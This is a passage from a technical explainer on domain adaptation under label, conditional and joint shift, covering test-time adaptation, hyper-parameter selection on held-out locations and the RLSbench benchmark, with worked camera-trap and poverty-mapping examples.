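with the sum taken over the classes, reproduces the new inputs exactly. The puma classifier shows how much this matters. At the old cameras, 90% of flagged animals and 10% of the others were pumas. If the classifier flags 34% of animals at a new camera, all of these explanations fit:

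| v(puma) / v(deer) | Shift | Pumas among flagged animals | Pumas among the others | Pumas overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covariate only | 90% | 10% | 37% |
| 3/7 | Label only | 79% | 5% | 30% |
| 1/9 | Both | 50% | 1% | 18% |

Other values of v would give any share from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. He et al. proposed joint importance aligning, a method that can estimate both factors without new labels. Tasche advised caution about using it because, without further assumptions, more than one answer fits the data.

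*Factorizable joint shift revisited* adds such an assumption by requiring v(y) to equal the true ratio of new to old class frequencies. Equivalently, u(x) must average 1 within each class at the old location. The EM algorithm of Saerens and colleagues then estimates the new class frequencies, and a covariate shift accounts for any remaining mismatch in the inputs. This selects the 30% row of the table. The resulting predictions are the same as those from EM under pure label shift, so the assumption makes the old correction right in more situations but doesn't provide a better one.

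Some joint shifts fall outside the assumption, including the one at the camera described earlier, with 10% pumas and flag rates of 70% and 30%. If the flag is the only input, factorizable joint shift preserves the odds ratio between flags and species. At the old cameras, the odds of a puma were 81 times as high for a flagged animal as for an unflagged one, as they are in every row of the table. At the camera with flag rates of 70% and 30%, they were 5.4 times as high.

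EM can have many solutions when the label is a number, like the wealth index in PovertyMap. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* gives an example with a real-valued label and an input that takes only two values, one of which has a frequency of 40% at the new location. From three different starting guesses, the algorithm matched this frequency almost perfectly but produced clearly different label distributions. The old label distribution is the obvious starting guess, but the new data provide no evidence for preferring it.

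The paper also connects this assumption to generalized label shift. If h(x) preserves everything that x reveals about the label at both locations, generalized label shift implies factorizable joint shift with the added constraint, so developers could skip the search for h and use EM on the original inputs. That condition is hard to meet for camera traps. If particular waterholes helped to predict the species at the old cameras, as Koh and colleagues suspect, an h that removes backgrounds discards information about the old labels and the implication fails.

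### How quickly test-time adaptation can recover

Tent and similar methods do not estimate which distribution has changed. They assume that reducing a proxy loss, such as entropy, also reduces the true loss. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, state this assumption in terms of the gradients of the two losses:

(proxy gradient) · (true gradient) ≥ α ‖true gradient‖² − ζ

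When α is large, a step that lowers the proxy loss also substantially lowers the true loss. The term ζ allows for misalignment between the two losses.

Suppose the distribution changes once and then stays fixed. The **recovery complexity** τ(ε, δ) is the smallest number of steps after which the probability of an excess loss above ε is at most δ at each step. Excess loss is measured relative to the model with the lowest proxy loss among those close to the original. This model also has nearly the lowest true loss among them when ζ is small, but when ζ is large it could perform poorly, for example by labeling every animal a deer.

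For perfectly aligned losses, Zhou and colleagues proved that any method which learns only from proxy gradients needs at least on the order of

C / (B α² ε)

steps in the worst case, where B is the batch size and C ≥ 1 measures the correlation between inputs. Plain gradient descent achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the alignment α makes recovery take four times as long. Correlation reduces the information in a batch: if the paper's measure of dependence falls to a quarter with each step, C is 5, and a batch of 200 photographs is worth only 40 independent ones.

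The guarantee for gradient descent also requires ζ to be small compared with ε and δ. Zhou and colleagues' lower bound becomes smaller as ζ grows, so it does not prove their conclusion that no algorithm can guarantee recovery without this condition.

The main theorem extends the result to a stream of T steps with K substantial shifts. The expected share of steps with an excess loss above the target is at most

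δ + (K + 1) τ / T

Over 10,000 steps with nine shifts, a recovery time of 100 steps and δ = 5%, the bound is 5% + 10% = 15%. With 99 shifts it exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Approximating gradual drift as a series of small jumps introduces error, and the target cannot be smaller than that error.

In experiments on three sets of artificially corrupted images, the measured alignment was positive and Tent improved accuracy for all 15 types of corruption in each set. When successive inputs were strongly correlated, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. Camera traps can produce such inputs, since one herd may fill many photographs in a row. A developer cannot measure the alignment during deployment without labels.

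### Learning from how other locations differ

Data from many locations can show developers how locations tend to differ. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that the relevant conditional distributions at every location, including the new one, are mixtures of a limited number of patterns. If each species' appearance varied only between a wet-season and a dry-season pattern, a new camera would add one unknown mixing weight per species instead of a whole unknown distribution. Under further conditions, the unlabelled inputs then determine the new joint distribution. The assumption would fail if the new camera recorded snow and no training camera had.

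*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) tests the weaker assumption that the size of the observable covariate shift predicts the size of the hidden conditional shift. Conditional shift here means a change in p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes among people with the same observed characteristics. The paper covers 680 studies in which researchers at 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses with different participants. Re-weighting participants so that their observed characteristics match across sites removes the covariate shift, and the remaining difference between the sites' results reflects conditional shift.

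The conditional shift between sites was often substantial but usually no larger than the covariate shift. This pattern appeared only after the team standardised both shifts by dividing each change by the natural variability of the quantity concerned.

The team explains the pattern with a model in which sites differ through many small random changes. If those changes affect observed and unobserved characteristics alike, both standardised shifts have a similar typical size. The team used this relation to build intervals for the result at a new site from its participants' observed characteristics, and found the intervals reliable.

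The relation need not hold elsewhere. For example, two hospitals with different ventilation policies could have a large conditional shift and no covariate shift. The evidence for the relation comes from average effects in experiments on people, and a classifier's errors on individual photographs may behave differently. Even where the relation holds, it limits only the size of the hidden change, not its direction, so a developer could use it to widen the uncertainty around a prediction but not to correct the prediction.

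## Tuning the adaptation on data from other locations

Developers with labelled data from several locations can simulate a deployment by leaving one location out of training, running the adaptation there as if the location were new, and using its labels only to score the predictions. They can repeat this with different settings to see which would have worked under the conditional shift at that location.

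Faruk Ahmed studied this approach in work listed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Ahmed started from the online methods of Wu and colleagues and noted that nobody had yet considered how conditional shift alongside label shift affects them. Ahmed tested online adaptation on three synthetic and two realistic datasets, which included both classification and regression tasks. Adding hyper-parameters to account for conditional shift, learned on "appropriate validation sets", improved performance.

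The choice of validation sets matters a lot. A few hyper-parameters can capture only something that the validation locations and the new location have in common, not how the appearance of every class changes at the new location.

### The puma camera with an adjustable correction

The puma-and-deer classifier can illustrate what an extra hyper-parameter might do. The setting and all the numbers are made up, not taken from Ahmed's study.

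Developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of both species, and at the old cameras it flags 90% of pumas and 10% of deer. Let λ be the trust that the method places in its estimate of the new puma share:

share used = 50% + λ × (estimated share − 50%)

With λ = 0, the method keeps the training share. With λ = 1, it uses the estimate unchanged, and above 1 it amplifies the estimated change. The method limits the result to between 0% and 100%.

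Validation photographs from the training cameras provide no evidence about how far to trust the estimate when the flag rates change, because they are constant in these photographs. If developers resample the photographs so that 10% show pumas, the classifier flags 18% of the animals, the estimate is exactly 10%, and full trust (λ = 1) is best. If they keep the original half-and-half mixture, the estimate is 50% and every λ gives the same predictions, apart from sampling noise, which favours λ = 0.

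Now suppose the developers have also held out a whole camera, where 10% of the animals are pumas and the classifier flags 70% of pumas and 30% of deer. It flags 34% of all animals there, and the ordinary estimate is 30%. Setting λ = 2 gives 50% + 2 × (30% − 50%) = 10%, which is correct. This is the same as putting the held-out camera's own flag rates into the estimator:

(0.34 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1

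The flag rates for the two species differ by 40 points at this camera instead of 80, so a given change in the mix of species changes the flagged share by only half as much. Setting λ = 2 compensates for the smaller change.

The developers then deploy the system with λ = 2 at a new camera, which also has 10% pumas but has kept the old flag rates. The classifier flags 18% of the animals, and the tuned estimate is

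(0.18 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.3

The method raises the estimated puma share from −30% to zero. Re-weighting then multiplies every puma probability by zero, so the system never predicts a puma. The untuned correction would have given the right share.

A negative share is at least a warning that the tuned rates do not hold here. Other mismatches give no such warning. If 40% of the animals at a camera were pumas and the old flag rates still applied, the model would flag 42% of animals, and the tuned rates would give a plausible but wrong estimate of 30% pumas.

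The table shows the Brier score (lower is better) for different values of λ at three cameras, each with pumas in 10% of its photographs. As before, the classifier gives flagged photographs a 0.9 probability of puma and all others 0.1.

| λ | Flags 90% of pumas, 10% of deer | Flags 70%, 30% | Flags 70%, 60% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.466 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.229 | 0.488 | 0.263 |
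| 1 | 0.055 | 0.202 | 0.509 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.550 | 0.255 |

Each camera has a different best setting. If all three served as validation locations, λ = 1 and λ = 2 would nearly tie on average. A cautious developer who looked only at the worst camera would instead choose λ = 0, which leaves the model uncorrected. The choice therefore also depends on how the developer combines results across locations.

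At the 70% and 30% camera, λ = 2 gives the correct frequency but scores 0.114, when the best possible score is 0.084. The score is worse because re-weighting treats a flag as nine times as likely for a puma as for a deer, and at this camera it is only 7/3 times as likely. A second hyper-parameter, κ, could weaken the evidence by replacing 9 with 9^κ. Solving 9^κ = 7/3 gives κ = 0.39, and with both hyper-parameters the score falls to 0.084.

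This works so well because both flag rates moved by the same amount. At the 70% and 60% camera, flagged photographs would need κ = 0.07 and the others κ = 0.13, so no single value is exactly right. Developers could add a separate hyper-parameter for each group, or for each species, but each addition makes it easier to overfit to the validation cameras.

### Continuous targets

Ahmed's study included regression, where the target is a number, such as the wealth index in PovertyMap. The re-weighting formula still applies, with densities in place of class frequencies, but the model has to output a distribution over possible values of y because a single predicted number can't be re-weighted. The corrected prediction that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the re-weighted distribution.

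For example, suppose wealth y is normally distributed at the old locations with mean 0 and variance 1. The network reduces each satellite image to one reading x, which equals y plus a normal error with variance 1. The best prediction is then x/2, halfway between the reading and the old mean. In a new country with mean m and the same variance, re-weighting changes the prediction to (x + m)/2. If m is 0.8, the prediction for a village with a reading of 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

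The new mean, m, can be estimated from unlabelled images. The original model's average prediction in the new country is m/2, so doubling it gives m. The factor of one half takes the place of the confusion matrix because it describes how strongly the predictions respond to a change in the target.

Conditional shift misleads this estimate in much the same way as with the pumas. Suppose that metal roofs are common in the new country at every level of wealth, and make every reading 0.3 too high. The average prediction is then (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55, and the estimated mean is 1.1. These are the resulting predictions:

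| Method | Prediction | Error common to all places |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | x/2 | 0.25 too low |
| Label-shift correction | (x + 1.1)/2 | 0.30 too high |
| Correct for this country | (x − 0.3 + 0.8)/2 = (x + 0.5)/2 | None |

The correction makes the predictions slightly worse. Multiplying the estimated mean by a trust setting of 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 removes the shared error, and a developer could find that value using a held-out country with the same kind of roofs. In a country where readings are 0.3 too low, the estimated mean is 0.5 and the right multiplier is 2.2. Using 0.45 there would underestimate every place by 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary correction.

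Constant errors like these do not affect the Pearson correlation, PovertyMap's usual score, so developers could not use it to choose the multiplier on validation data. They could use squared error instead.

*Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) covers label shift, which it calls "target shift", as well as conditional shift and joint shift, provided that p(x|y) changes only within certain constraints. It corrects for these shifts by re-weighting the training examples or transforming them, for instance by adding 0.3 to the readings in the wealth example. The constraints are essential because different combinations of shifts can produce exactly the same distribution of readings. In the wealth example, the new mean of 1.1 could be 0.8 from wealth and 0.3 from roofs, or 0.5 from wealth and 0.6 from roofs.

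Estimating the whole density p_new(y), instead of just its mean, is difficult even under pure label shift. One could divide wealth into bands, treat them as classes and invert a confusion matrix, but places in neighbouring bands look almost alike, so narrower bands bring the matrix closer to singular. With normal errors of standard deviation σ, a ripple in the wealth distribution with a wavelength of 2σ appears in the distribution of readings at only 0.7% of its height. Recovering it would multiply the sampling noise at that wavelength by about 140.

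Practical estimators therefore have to restrict the shape of the density or prefer smooth solutions. *ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a nonparametric estimator for continuous target shift, which does not fix the shape in advance. Users then also have to choose how smooth the estimate should be.

### Held-out examples or held-out locations

Published experiments usually compare two ways of using labelled training locations. Pooled validation mixes held-out examples from all of them. Leave-one-location-out validation trains on all but one, scores the model on the one left out, and repeats this for each location. In DomainBed, a 2021 benchmark for models that must work in unseen settings, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared both methods with selection on the test location itself. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) summarises this comparison as showing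 why researchers must report the selection procedure along with the learning algorithm.

Leaving out whole locations looks like the better rehearsal, but Zaveri found no reliable gain from it. One experiment used PACS, which contains images in four visual styles, and a collection of reviews from four product categories. With one style or category as the test location, three remained for training and validation. Pooled validation chose the settings with the highest accuracy on mixed held-out examples. The alternative scored each candidate by

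½ × (average accuracy over the left-out locations) + ½ × (lowest accuracy among them)

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the share of examples the model gets right in each class, averaged over the classes. For each test location, Zaveri tried 100 candidate settings under each rule and repeated the search ten times. When the search used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far, the location-based rule changed accuracy in the test locations by −0.12 percentage points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). On the reviews, the rule did worse in nine of the ten searches. A version that gave the worst location less weight did slightly better than pooled validation on PACS and worse on the reviews.

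Zaveri then tried to develop a better rule. For two image benchmarks, VLCS and Office-Home, the study measured how well all 64 candidate settings performed in each test location. These results led to a two-step rule:

1. Keep the 16 candidates with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
2. Among them, choose the one with the highest average accuracy over the left-out locations, minus the standard deviation between those locations.

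For example, a candidate with accuracies of 70%, 72% and 74% scores 72 − 1.6 = 70.4, while one with 60%, 75% and 84% scores 73 − 9.9 = 63.1. The rule therefore selects the first candidate, whose average accuracy is slightly lower but whose results are more consistent.

Before looking at any results from two further benchmarks, Zaveri fixed the rule. TerraIncognita contains pictures from four camera-trap locations, and SVIRO contains images of the inside of ten car models. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy relative to pooled validation:

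| Benchmark | Average change (points) | Test locations improved | Test locations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.25 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, equally weighted | +0.10 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.69 to +0.96 points, so the data are compatible with modest harm or modest benefit. The rule gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 points on one car model. The search worked as intended, since for all 14 test locations it found settings with a better score over the left-out locations, but the better scores did not reliably carry over to the test locations.

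This evidence applies only indirectly to online adaptation, because Zaveri's settings, such as learning rates, weight decay and dropout, control ordinary training, and the models did not change after deployment. Pooled validation helps in choosing such settings, since a network that can barely tell animals apart at familiar cameras is unlikely to tell them apart elsewhere. It is much less useful for choosing λ in the puma example, because the estimate never goes wrong on photographs from the training cameras.

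The experiments also largely remove label shift. Balanced accuracy weights every class equally regardless of frequency, and Zaveri trained the image models in the later experiments on class-balanced batches. The results therefore do not contradict Ahmed's, but they are a reason to test whether a setting tuned on some locations helps at others, rather than assume it does because the validation procedure resembles deployment.

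Leave-one-location-out validation also requires many training runs when it is used to choose training settings. With nine training locations, each candidate needs nine extra runs, and Zaveri repeated each run with three random seeds. Testing 64 candidates takes 1,728 runs for each car model, compared with 192 for pooled validation. Tuning an adaptation method takes far fewer runs, because the same nine trained models can be used to test any number of candidates, as long as the settings affect only what happens after training. Developers can train one model for each left-out location, measure its confusion matrix on the remaining locations, and replay the same stream of inputs with every setting.

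### How many held-out locations are enough

A thousand photographs from one camera show precisely how a setting performs there, but they provide only one example of how cameras differ. Suppose that 80% of cameras have the 90% and 10% flag rates from the puma example, 20% have rates of 70% and 30%, and pumas appear in 10% of each camera's photographs. Over many cameras, the average Brier score is then 0.084 with λ = 1 and 0.103 with λ = 2, so λ = 1 is the better choice.

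Developers who choose between the two on held-out cameras will pick λ = 2 if more than 34% of those cameras happen to have the changed rates. The chance of this mistake falls slowly, even if the developers can measure the score at each camera exactly:

| Held-out cameras | Chance of choosing the wrong setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 32 | 4% |

iWildCam has 32 validation cameras, while PovertyMap has only four or five validation countries in each split. The calculation treats the cameras as independent draws from the same population as the new camera. Cameras in one reserve share vegetation, climate and perhaps equipment, so 32 of them may provide only as much information as far fewer independent cameras.

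Choosing reliably between two settings takes more locations when their average difference is small compared with how much the difference varies across locations. In Zaveri's results, which cover 14 test locations, the interval around the average gain of 0.10 points extends about 0.8 points in each direction. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of locations, so separating a gain of 0.10 points from zero would take roughly a thousand locations of similar variability, while a handful would be enough to detect a gain of two points.

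Even a fairly large set of validation cameras can be a poor guide to performance at other cameras. In Koh and colleagues' iWildCam results, accuracy was lower at the validation cameras than at the test cameras, while macro F1 was higher. A developer should therefore look at the scores for individual held-out locations as well as the average. If λ = 1 scores best at 30 of 32 cameras, it is a fairly safe choice. But if λ = 0 is best at half of the cameras and λ = 2 at the rest, λ = 1 may have the best average score without being best at any camera.

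### Settings taken from other benchmarks

Researchers who have no spare locations in a dataset sometimes tune on a different dataset. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) tunes the learning rate of its continual-learning component this way. That component updates a model over a sequence of tasks. For each benchmark, the team chose the rate with the best average validation score on other benchmarks that shared neither its images nor its kind of shift, and kept that rate fixed during the evaluation.

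The selected rates were 0.00003 for ResNets and 0.00001 for vision transformers, another type of image network. Selecting on all the other benchmarks, including those with a similar kind of shift, gave the same rates. This is mildly reassuring, but the candidate rates were about a factor of three apart, so the procedure could not detect smaller differences in the best rate. For some ResNets, the team used a rate it had selected with a different ResNet on different images.

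*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that the transfer can also fail. The methods it covers use one copy of a network to provide training targets for another. The team tuned the learning rate on long streams from ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, and used it on all the other datasets. This improved two existing methods, AdaContrast and RoTTA, but a third, CoTTA, was more accurate with its default learning rate.

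The paper's modified approach consistently did better than AdaContrast and RoTTA, even after this tuning. When the team instead chose the learning rate for each dataset using its test labels, some original methods, including CoTTA, could outperform the modified version. A published ranking of adaptation methods may therefore partly reflect how well each method's learning rate was chosen.

A learning rate may transfer more easily than λ, though the evidence is mixed even for learning rates. The best learning rate depends on the network and the noise in its gradients, which may be similar across datasets, while the best λ depends on how a classifier's errors change between particular locations.

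### Choosing settings without labels

If no labelled location resembles the new one, developers can try to estimate each setting's error from the unlabelled inputs there. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for simulations, uses importance-weighted validation for this. The method gives each old labelled example a weight according to how common such inputs are at the new location:

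expected new loss = old average of β(x) × loss, where β(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Estimating β requires only inputs, but the equation holds only under covariate shift. SIMSHIFT's second selection method, Deep Embedded Validation, also assumes covariate shift. This assumption is plausible for a simulation, where the physical equations relating inputs to outputs stay the same. It fails at a camera where the species frequencies have changed.

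The puma camera with flag rates of 70% and 30% shows what then happens. The classifier flags half of the animals at the old cameras and 34% at this one, so β is 0.68 for flagged photographs and 1.32 for the others. Importance weighting changes how often each kind of photograph counts, but it still assumes that 90% of flagged animals are pumas. It gives these Brier scores:

| λ | Estimated score | Actual score |
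|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.114 |

The estimated order is the exact reverse of the actual one. Importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same, in which case a calibrated model needs no correction, so validation will always select λ = 0, apart from sampling noise. Weighting the old examples by estimated class frequencies assumes label shift, which implies λ = 1, so validation would likewise always select that setting.

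Another approach is to prefer settings that make the model confident or consistent. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical image segmentation, reports that performance is highly sensitive to the learning rate, the number of update steps and the number of layers that may change. Grid search, which tries combinations of settings and compares their scores, is infeasible without a validation set, so existing methods typically use the entropy or consistency of the predictions as a substitute for accuracy. These signals fluctuate substantially under noise and domain shifts, which makes performance unstable across medical centres.

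Choosing λ by lowest entropy can also pick the worst setting. At the puma camera that kept its old flag rates, λ = 2 is the only setting under which the model never finds a puma, because it gives every photograph a zero probability of showing one. These predictions have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so λ = 2 would be chosen over the correct λ = 1, with an entropy of 0.18, and over no correction, with 0.33.

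The medical benchmark paper recommends developing methods that remain stable over a wide range of settings, and methods that use signals from each case to decide whether to update, how far and in which layers. The second approach still needs a signal that tracks accuracy better than entropy does.

Some online algorithms avoid choosing one setting beforehand. ATLAS, described earlier, runs several learning rates in parallel, and the tracker in *Online Label Shift* doesn't require knowing in advance how much the frequencies will drift. Both compare candidates using estimates that assume a fixed p(x|y), so they can select the wrong one under conditional shift. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* doesn't make this assumption but needs labels. In each round, its algorithm uses part of the new labelled data to train its models and the rest to set each model's weight. It uses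 log₂ T weights for T rounds, or about 13 for 10,000 rounds. The approach works best when the distribution usually stays the same from one round to the next, because the weights are based on data that has already arrived.

### Tuning on the test location

The simplest way to choose a setting in an experiment is to try every setting on the test location and report the best score, but this requires labels from that location, which a deployed system does not have. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) notes that several adaptation methods have used this "oracle selection", while others relied on labelled data from the training domain or on dedicated validation sets.

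Oracle selection exaggerates performance in two ways. First, it adapts the setting to each location, which nobody could do in advance. At the three puma cameras with 10% pumas, an oracle would choose λ = 1, 2 and 0 in turn and achieve an average Brier score of 0.212, while the best single λ in the table achieves 0.255. This difference would remain even with unlimited photographs.

Noise in the measured accuracies adds to the exaggeration. Suppose that 64 settings are equally good and that each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the 64 scores will then be about 2.3 points too high on average. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because errors on the same test images tend to be similar for all settings. But a method with many settings still has more chances of a lucky score than a method with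 one setting or an unadapted model, so oracle selection favours complicated adaptation methods over simple ones.

A separate labelled validation split solves part of the problem. The histology paper chose its settings and stopping points on such a split and used the test set only for the final evaluation. It also cites earlier work that labelled 300 examples from the new domain for this purpose. With 300 examples and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. Such an estimate is precise enough to reject a learning rate that makes the model collapse, but not to choose reliably between settings with similar accuracy.

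Test labels can influence a result even when every setting is chosen on proper validation data. This can happen when researchers try several selection rules on a benchmark and report the best rule's score on that same benchmark. Zaveri avoided this by developing the two-step rule on VLCS and Office-Home and testing it on TerraIncognita and SVIRO. For an adaptation method meant for new cameras, the equivalent is to divide the available cameras into three groups: one for training the classifier, one for choosing the settings and the selection rule, and one that nobody examines until both are fixed.

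## RLSbench: thirteen methods tested on more than 500 shifts

Most public benchmarks for adaptation change how the inputs look but barely change the label frequencies, so a method that works only when those frequencies stay constant can still score well. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) varies the frequencies too. Its setting, called "relaxed label shift", is joint shift in which p(y) may change arbitrarily but p(x|y) changes only to a limited extent.

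Earlier papers on joint shift were hard to compare because they used different datasets, left out simple baselines, and in some cases chose settings with labels from the new location. Some also reported accuracy averaged over the classes, which hides the effect of label frequencies. A classifier that recognises 50% of pumas and 90% of deer has a class average of 70% everywhere, but at a camera with 10% pumas it is right 86% of the time. If re-weighting changes the two rates to 20% and 98%, the class average falls to 59%, although overall accuracy at that camera rises to 90%. Garg and colleagues measured overall accuracy.

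RLSbench gives each method the labelled training data and all the unlabelled inputs from the new location at once. The method adapts to a single fixed set of label frequencies, not to a stream.

### How the shift pairs are built

The team's slides on *RLSBench* list 14 datasets: eleven of images, two of tables and one of text. The image datasets include CIFAR-10, Office-Home, and the tumour and land-use datasets from WILDS. The tables cover census records and hospital readmissions, and the text dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or not. Together the datasets provide 56 pairs of distributions, one for training and one new, with little or no label shift between the two in the original data.

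To add label shift, the team resampled the new data and left the training data unchanged. They drew the new class frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of frequencies that add up to one. A parameter α controls how far the draws scatter around the original frequencies. At α = 10 they usually stay fairly close, and at α = 0.5 a few classes tend to dominate. The team used α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5 as well as the unchanged frequencies, which gave 560 pairs. They trained more than 30,000 models.

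Resampling changes how many examples of a class appear but not what they look like, so the researchers could increase the label shift while holding the conditional shift constant, which is impossible with a real camera. The design leaves out any link between the two shifts, such as a dry season that changes both the mix of species and the background.

The limit on conditional shift is less precise. Formally, it is

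max over y of D(p_old(x|y), p_new(x|y)) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of distance between distributions. Garg and colleagues did not measure ε for real data and instead chose datasets whose changes seemed natural. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, a 2025 paper that adopts their definition, illustrates the difficulty. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of the same kinds of photographs, and finds from visual inspection that even this difference may not be small. Its experiments use artificial alterations of the test images instead, so that the size of the shift is under control.

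### The methods

The benchmark compares three families of methods with ordinary training on labelled data:

| Family | Methods | Use of the unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant training | DANN, CDANN, and a weighted version of each | Make the features of old and new inputs alike |
| Self-training | Pseudo-Label, FixMatch, Noisy Student, SENTRY | Train the network on its own predictions |
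| Test-time adaptation | Tent, new batch statistics, CORAL | Adjust a network after ordinary training |

CDANN matches combinations of features and predicted classes, while DANN matches features alone. The weighted versions come from Tachet des Combes and colleagues. SENTRY makes the network more confident about images whose predicted class stays the same under random alterations, and less confident about the others.

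The team kept each method's specific settings fixed across datasets, following the recommendations in the original papers. They used accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution to decide when to stop training. Labels from the new distribution would have led to better stopping points, and this advantage grew as the label shift became more severe.

### Accuracy as the frequencies move away

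Methods from all three families faltered under severe label shift. Researchers already knew that domain-invariant training could fail this way, but Garg and colleagues found the same weakness in self-training and test-time adaptation.

The ranking of the methods by average accuracy depends on the type of data. "Plain classifier" means one trained only on labelled data, which is randomly altered during training if it consists of images. "Both steps" refers to the team's remedy of balancing the training data and then re-weighting the predictions.

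| Data | Adaptation methods below the plain classifier | Best without the remedy | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CORAL, SENTRY | FixMatch | FixMatch with both steps |
| Tables | DANN, CDANN and both weighted versions | Pseudo-Label | CDANN with both steps |
| Text | DANN | Pseudo-Label | Plain classifier with re-weighting |

On tabular data, all four domain-invariant methods did worse on average than no adaptation. They did better on images, perhaps because aligning features removes differences in visual style, which census records don't have. These results are averages over many pairs, so a method that beats the plain classifier on average can still do worse than it when label frequencies change a lot.

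Self-training, like Tent, can reinforce a network's errors. If the network predicts too many pumas at a new camera, it then trains on too many puma labels.

### Why aligning the features fails

DANN trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish old features from new ones, and trains the classifier's features so that the discriminator can't. If pumas make up 50% of the old photographs and 10% of the new ones, features that separate the species perfectly also let the discriminator distinguish the two collections, because the new one has far more deer. To prevent this, the network has to give some of the new deer the features of pumas.

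A short calculation gives the minimum damage. Let q_old and q_new be the true shares of pumas, and let a_old and a_new be the shares of photographs that the classifier labels as pumas.

1. A classifier's error rate is at least the difference between the predicted and the true share of pumas. The old error is therefore at least |a_old − q_old|, and the new error at least |a_new − q_new|.
2. The classifier uses only the features, so a_old and a_new can differ by at most d, the total variation distance between the old and new feature distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
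3. Combining the two gives

old error + new error ≥ |q_old − q_new| − d

With perfect alignment, d is zero and the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Training on labelled data keeps the error on the old data low, so most of the error falls on the new camera. A classifier can be right everywhere only if d is at least 0.4, so the features must stay different.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a similar bound using another measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The bound holds for any algorithm that learns such features, however much data it has. Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that methods which align features while minimising error on the old data are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. The argument also applies to CDANN, because matching combinations of features and predictions also matches the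 features.

One alternative is to require less alignment. In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) only limit how much more common features can be in the new data than in the old. At the puma camera, features that separate the species become 1.8 times as common for deer (90% against 50%) and 0.2 times as common for pumas, so a limit of 2 would let the network keep the species apart. Developers have to choose the limit without knowing how much the frequencies have changed.

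### Balancing the data, then re-weighting

Garg and colleagues' remedy can be added to most adaptation methods:

1. **Pseudo-balancing.** Before each pass through the data, sample the labelled examples so that every class is equally common. Predict a class for each unlabelled input with the current network, and sample these inputs so that every predicted class is equally common too. Then run the adaptation method on the two samples.
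2. **Re-weighting.** After training, estimate the new label frequencies with the confusion matrix or the EM method, and re-weight the classifier's outputs accordingly.

If the predictions were perfect, the first step would remove the label shift from training and the conflict it causes between alignment and accuracy. The second step is still necessary because the resulting classifier suits a location where all classes are equally common.

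Real predictions achieve only part of this. Take 1,000 unlabelled photographs, 100 of them of pumas, and the three pairs of flag rates used for the puma camera in earlier sections. Sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged photographs gives the following mixtures:

| Pumas flagged | Deer flagged | Pumas among flagged | Pumas among unflagged | Pumas in the "balanced" sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
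| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 70% | 30% | 21% | 5% | 13% |
| 70% | 60% | 11% | 8% | 10% |

In the first row, the gap between old and new frequencies shrinks from 40 points to 24, so the minimum total error under perfect alignment falls by the same amount. In the last row, pseudo-balancing doesn't help. The outcome then depends on whether the adaptation method improves the predictions enough to make the next round better balanced.

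Under large label shifts, the remedy often raised the accuracy of existing methods by 2 to 10 percentage points. When label frequencies had not changed, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Not all of the gain comes from repairing damage caused by adaptation, since re-weighting with good frequency estimates can also improve a classifier that was never adapted.

Pseudo-balancing helped most methods, while the benefit of re-weighting depended more on the method and the severity of the shift. On images, Noisy Student ranked slightly lower on average with both pseudo-balancing and re-weighting than with neither, and a plain classifier trained without image alterations ranked slightly lower after re-weighting. CORAL ranked near the bottom with or without the two steps.

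Re-weighting the plain classifier gave the second-best average on tabular data, behind only CDANN with both steps, and the best result on text. It takes much less computation than training an adaptation method, so it is worth trying first on tabular data or short texts, though a single text dataset is little evidence for text in general.

DANN and CDANN with both steps also did better than their weighted versions, and FixMatch with both steps did better than SENTRY. The weighted methods and SENTRY were designed for joint shift, so their low ranking is a strong reason to include simple baselines.

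### How well the frequencies can be estimated

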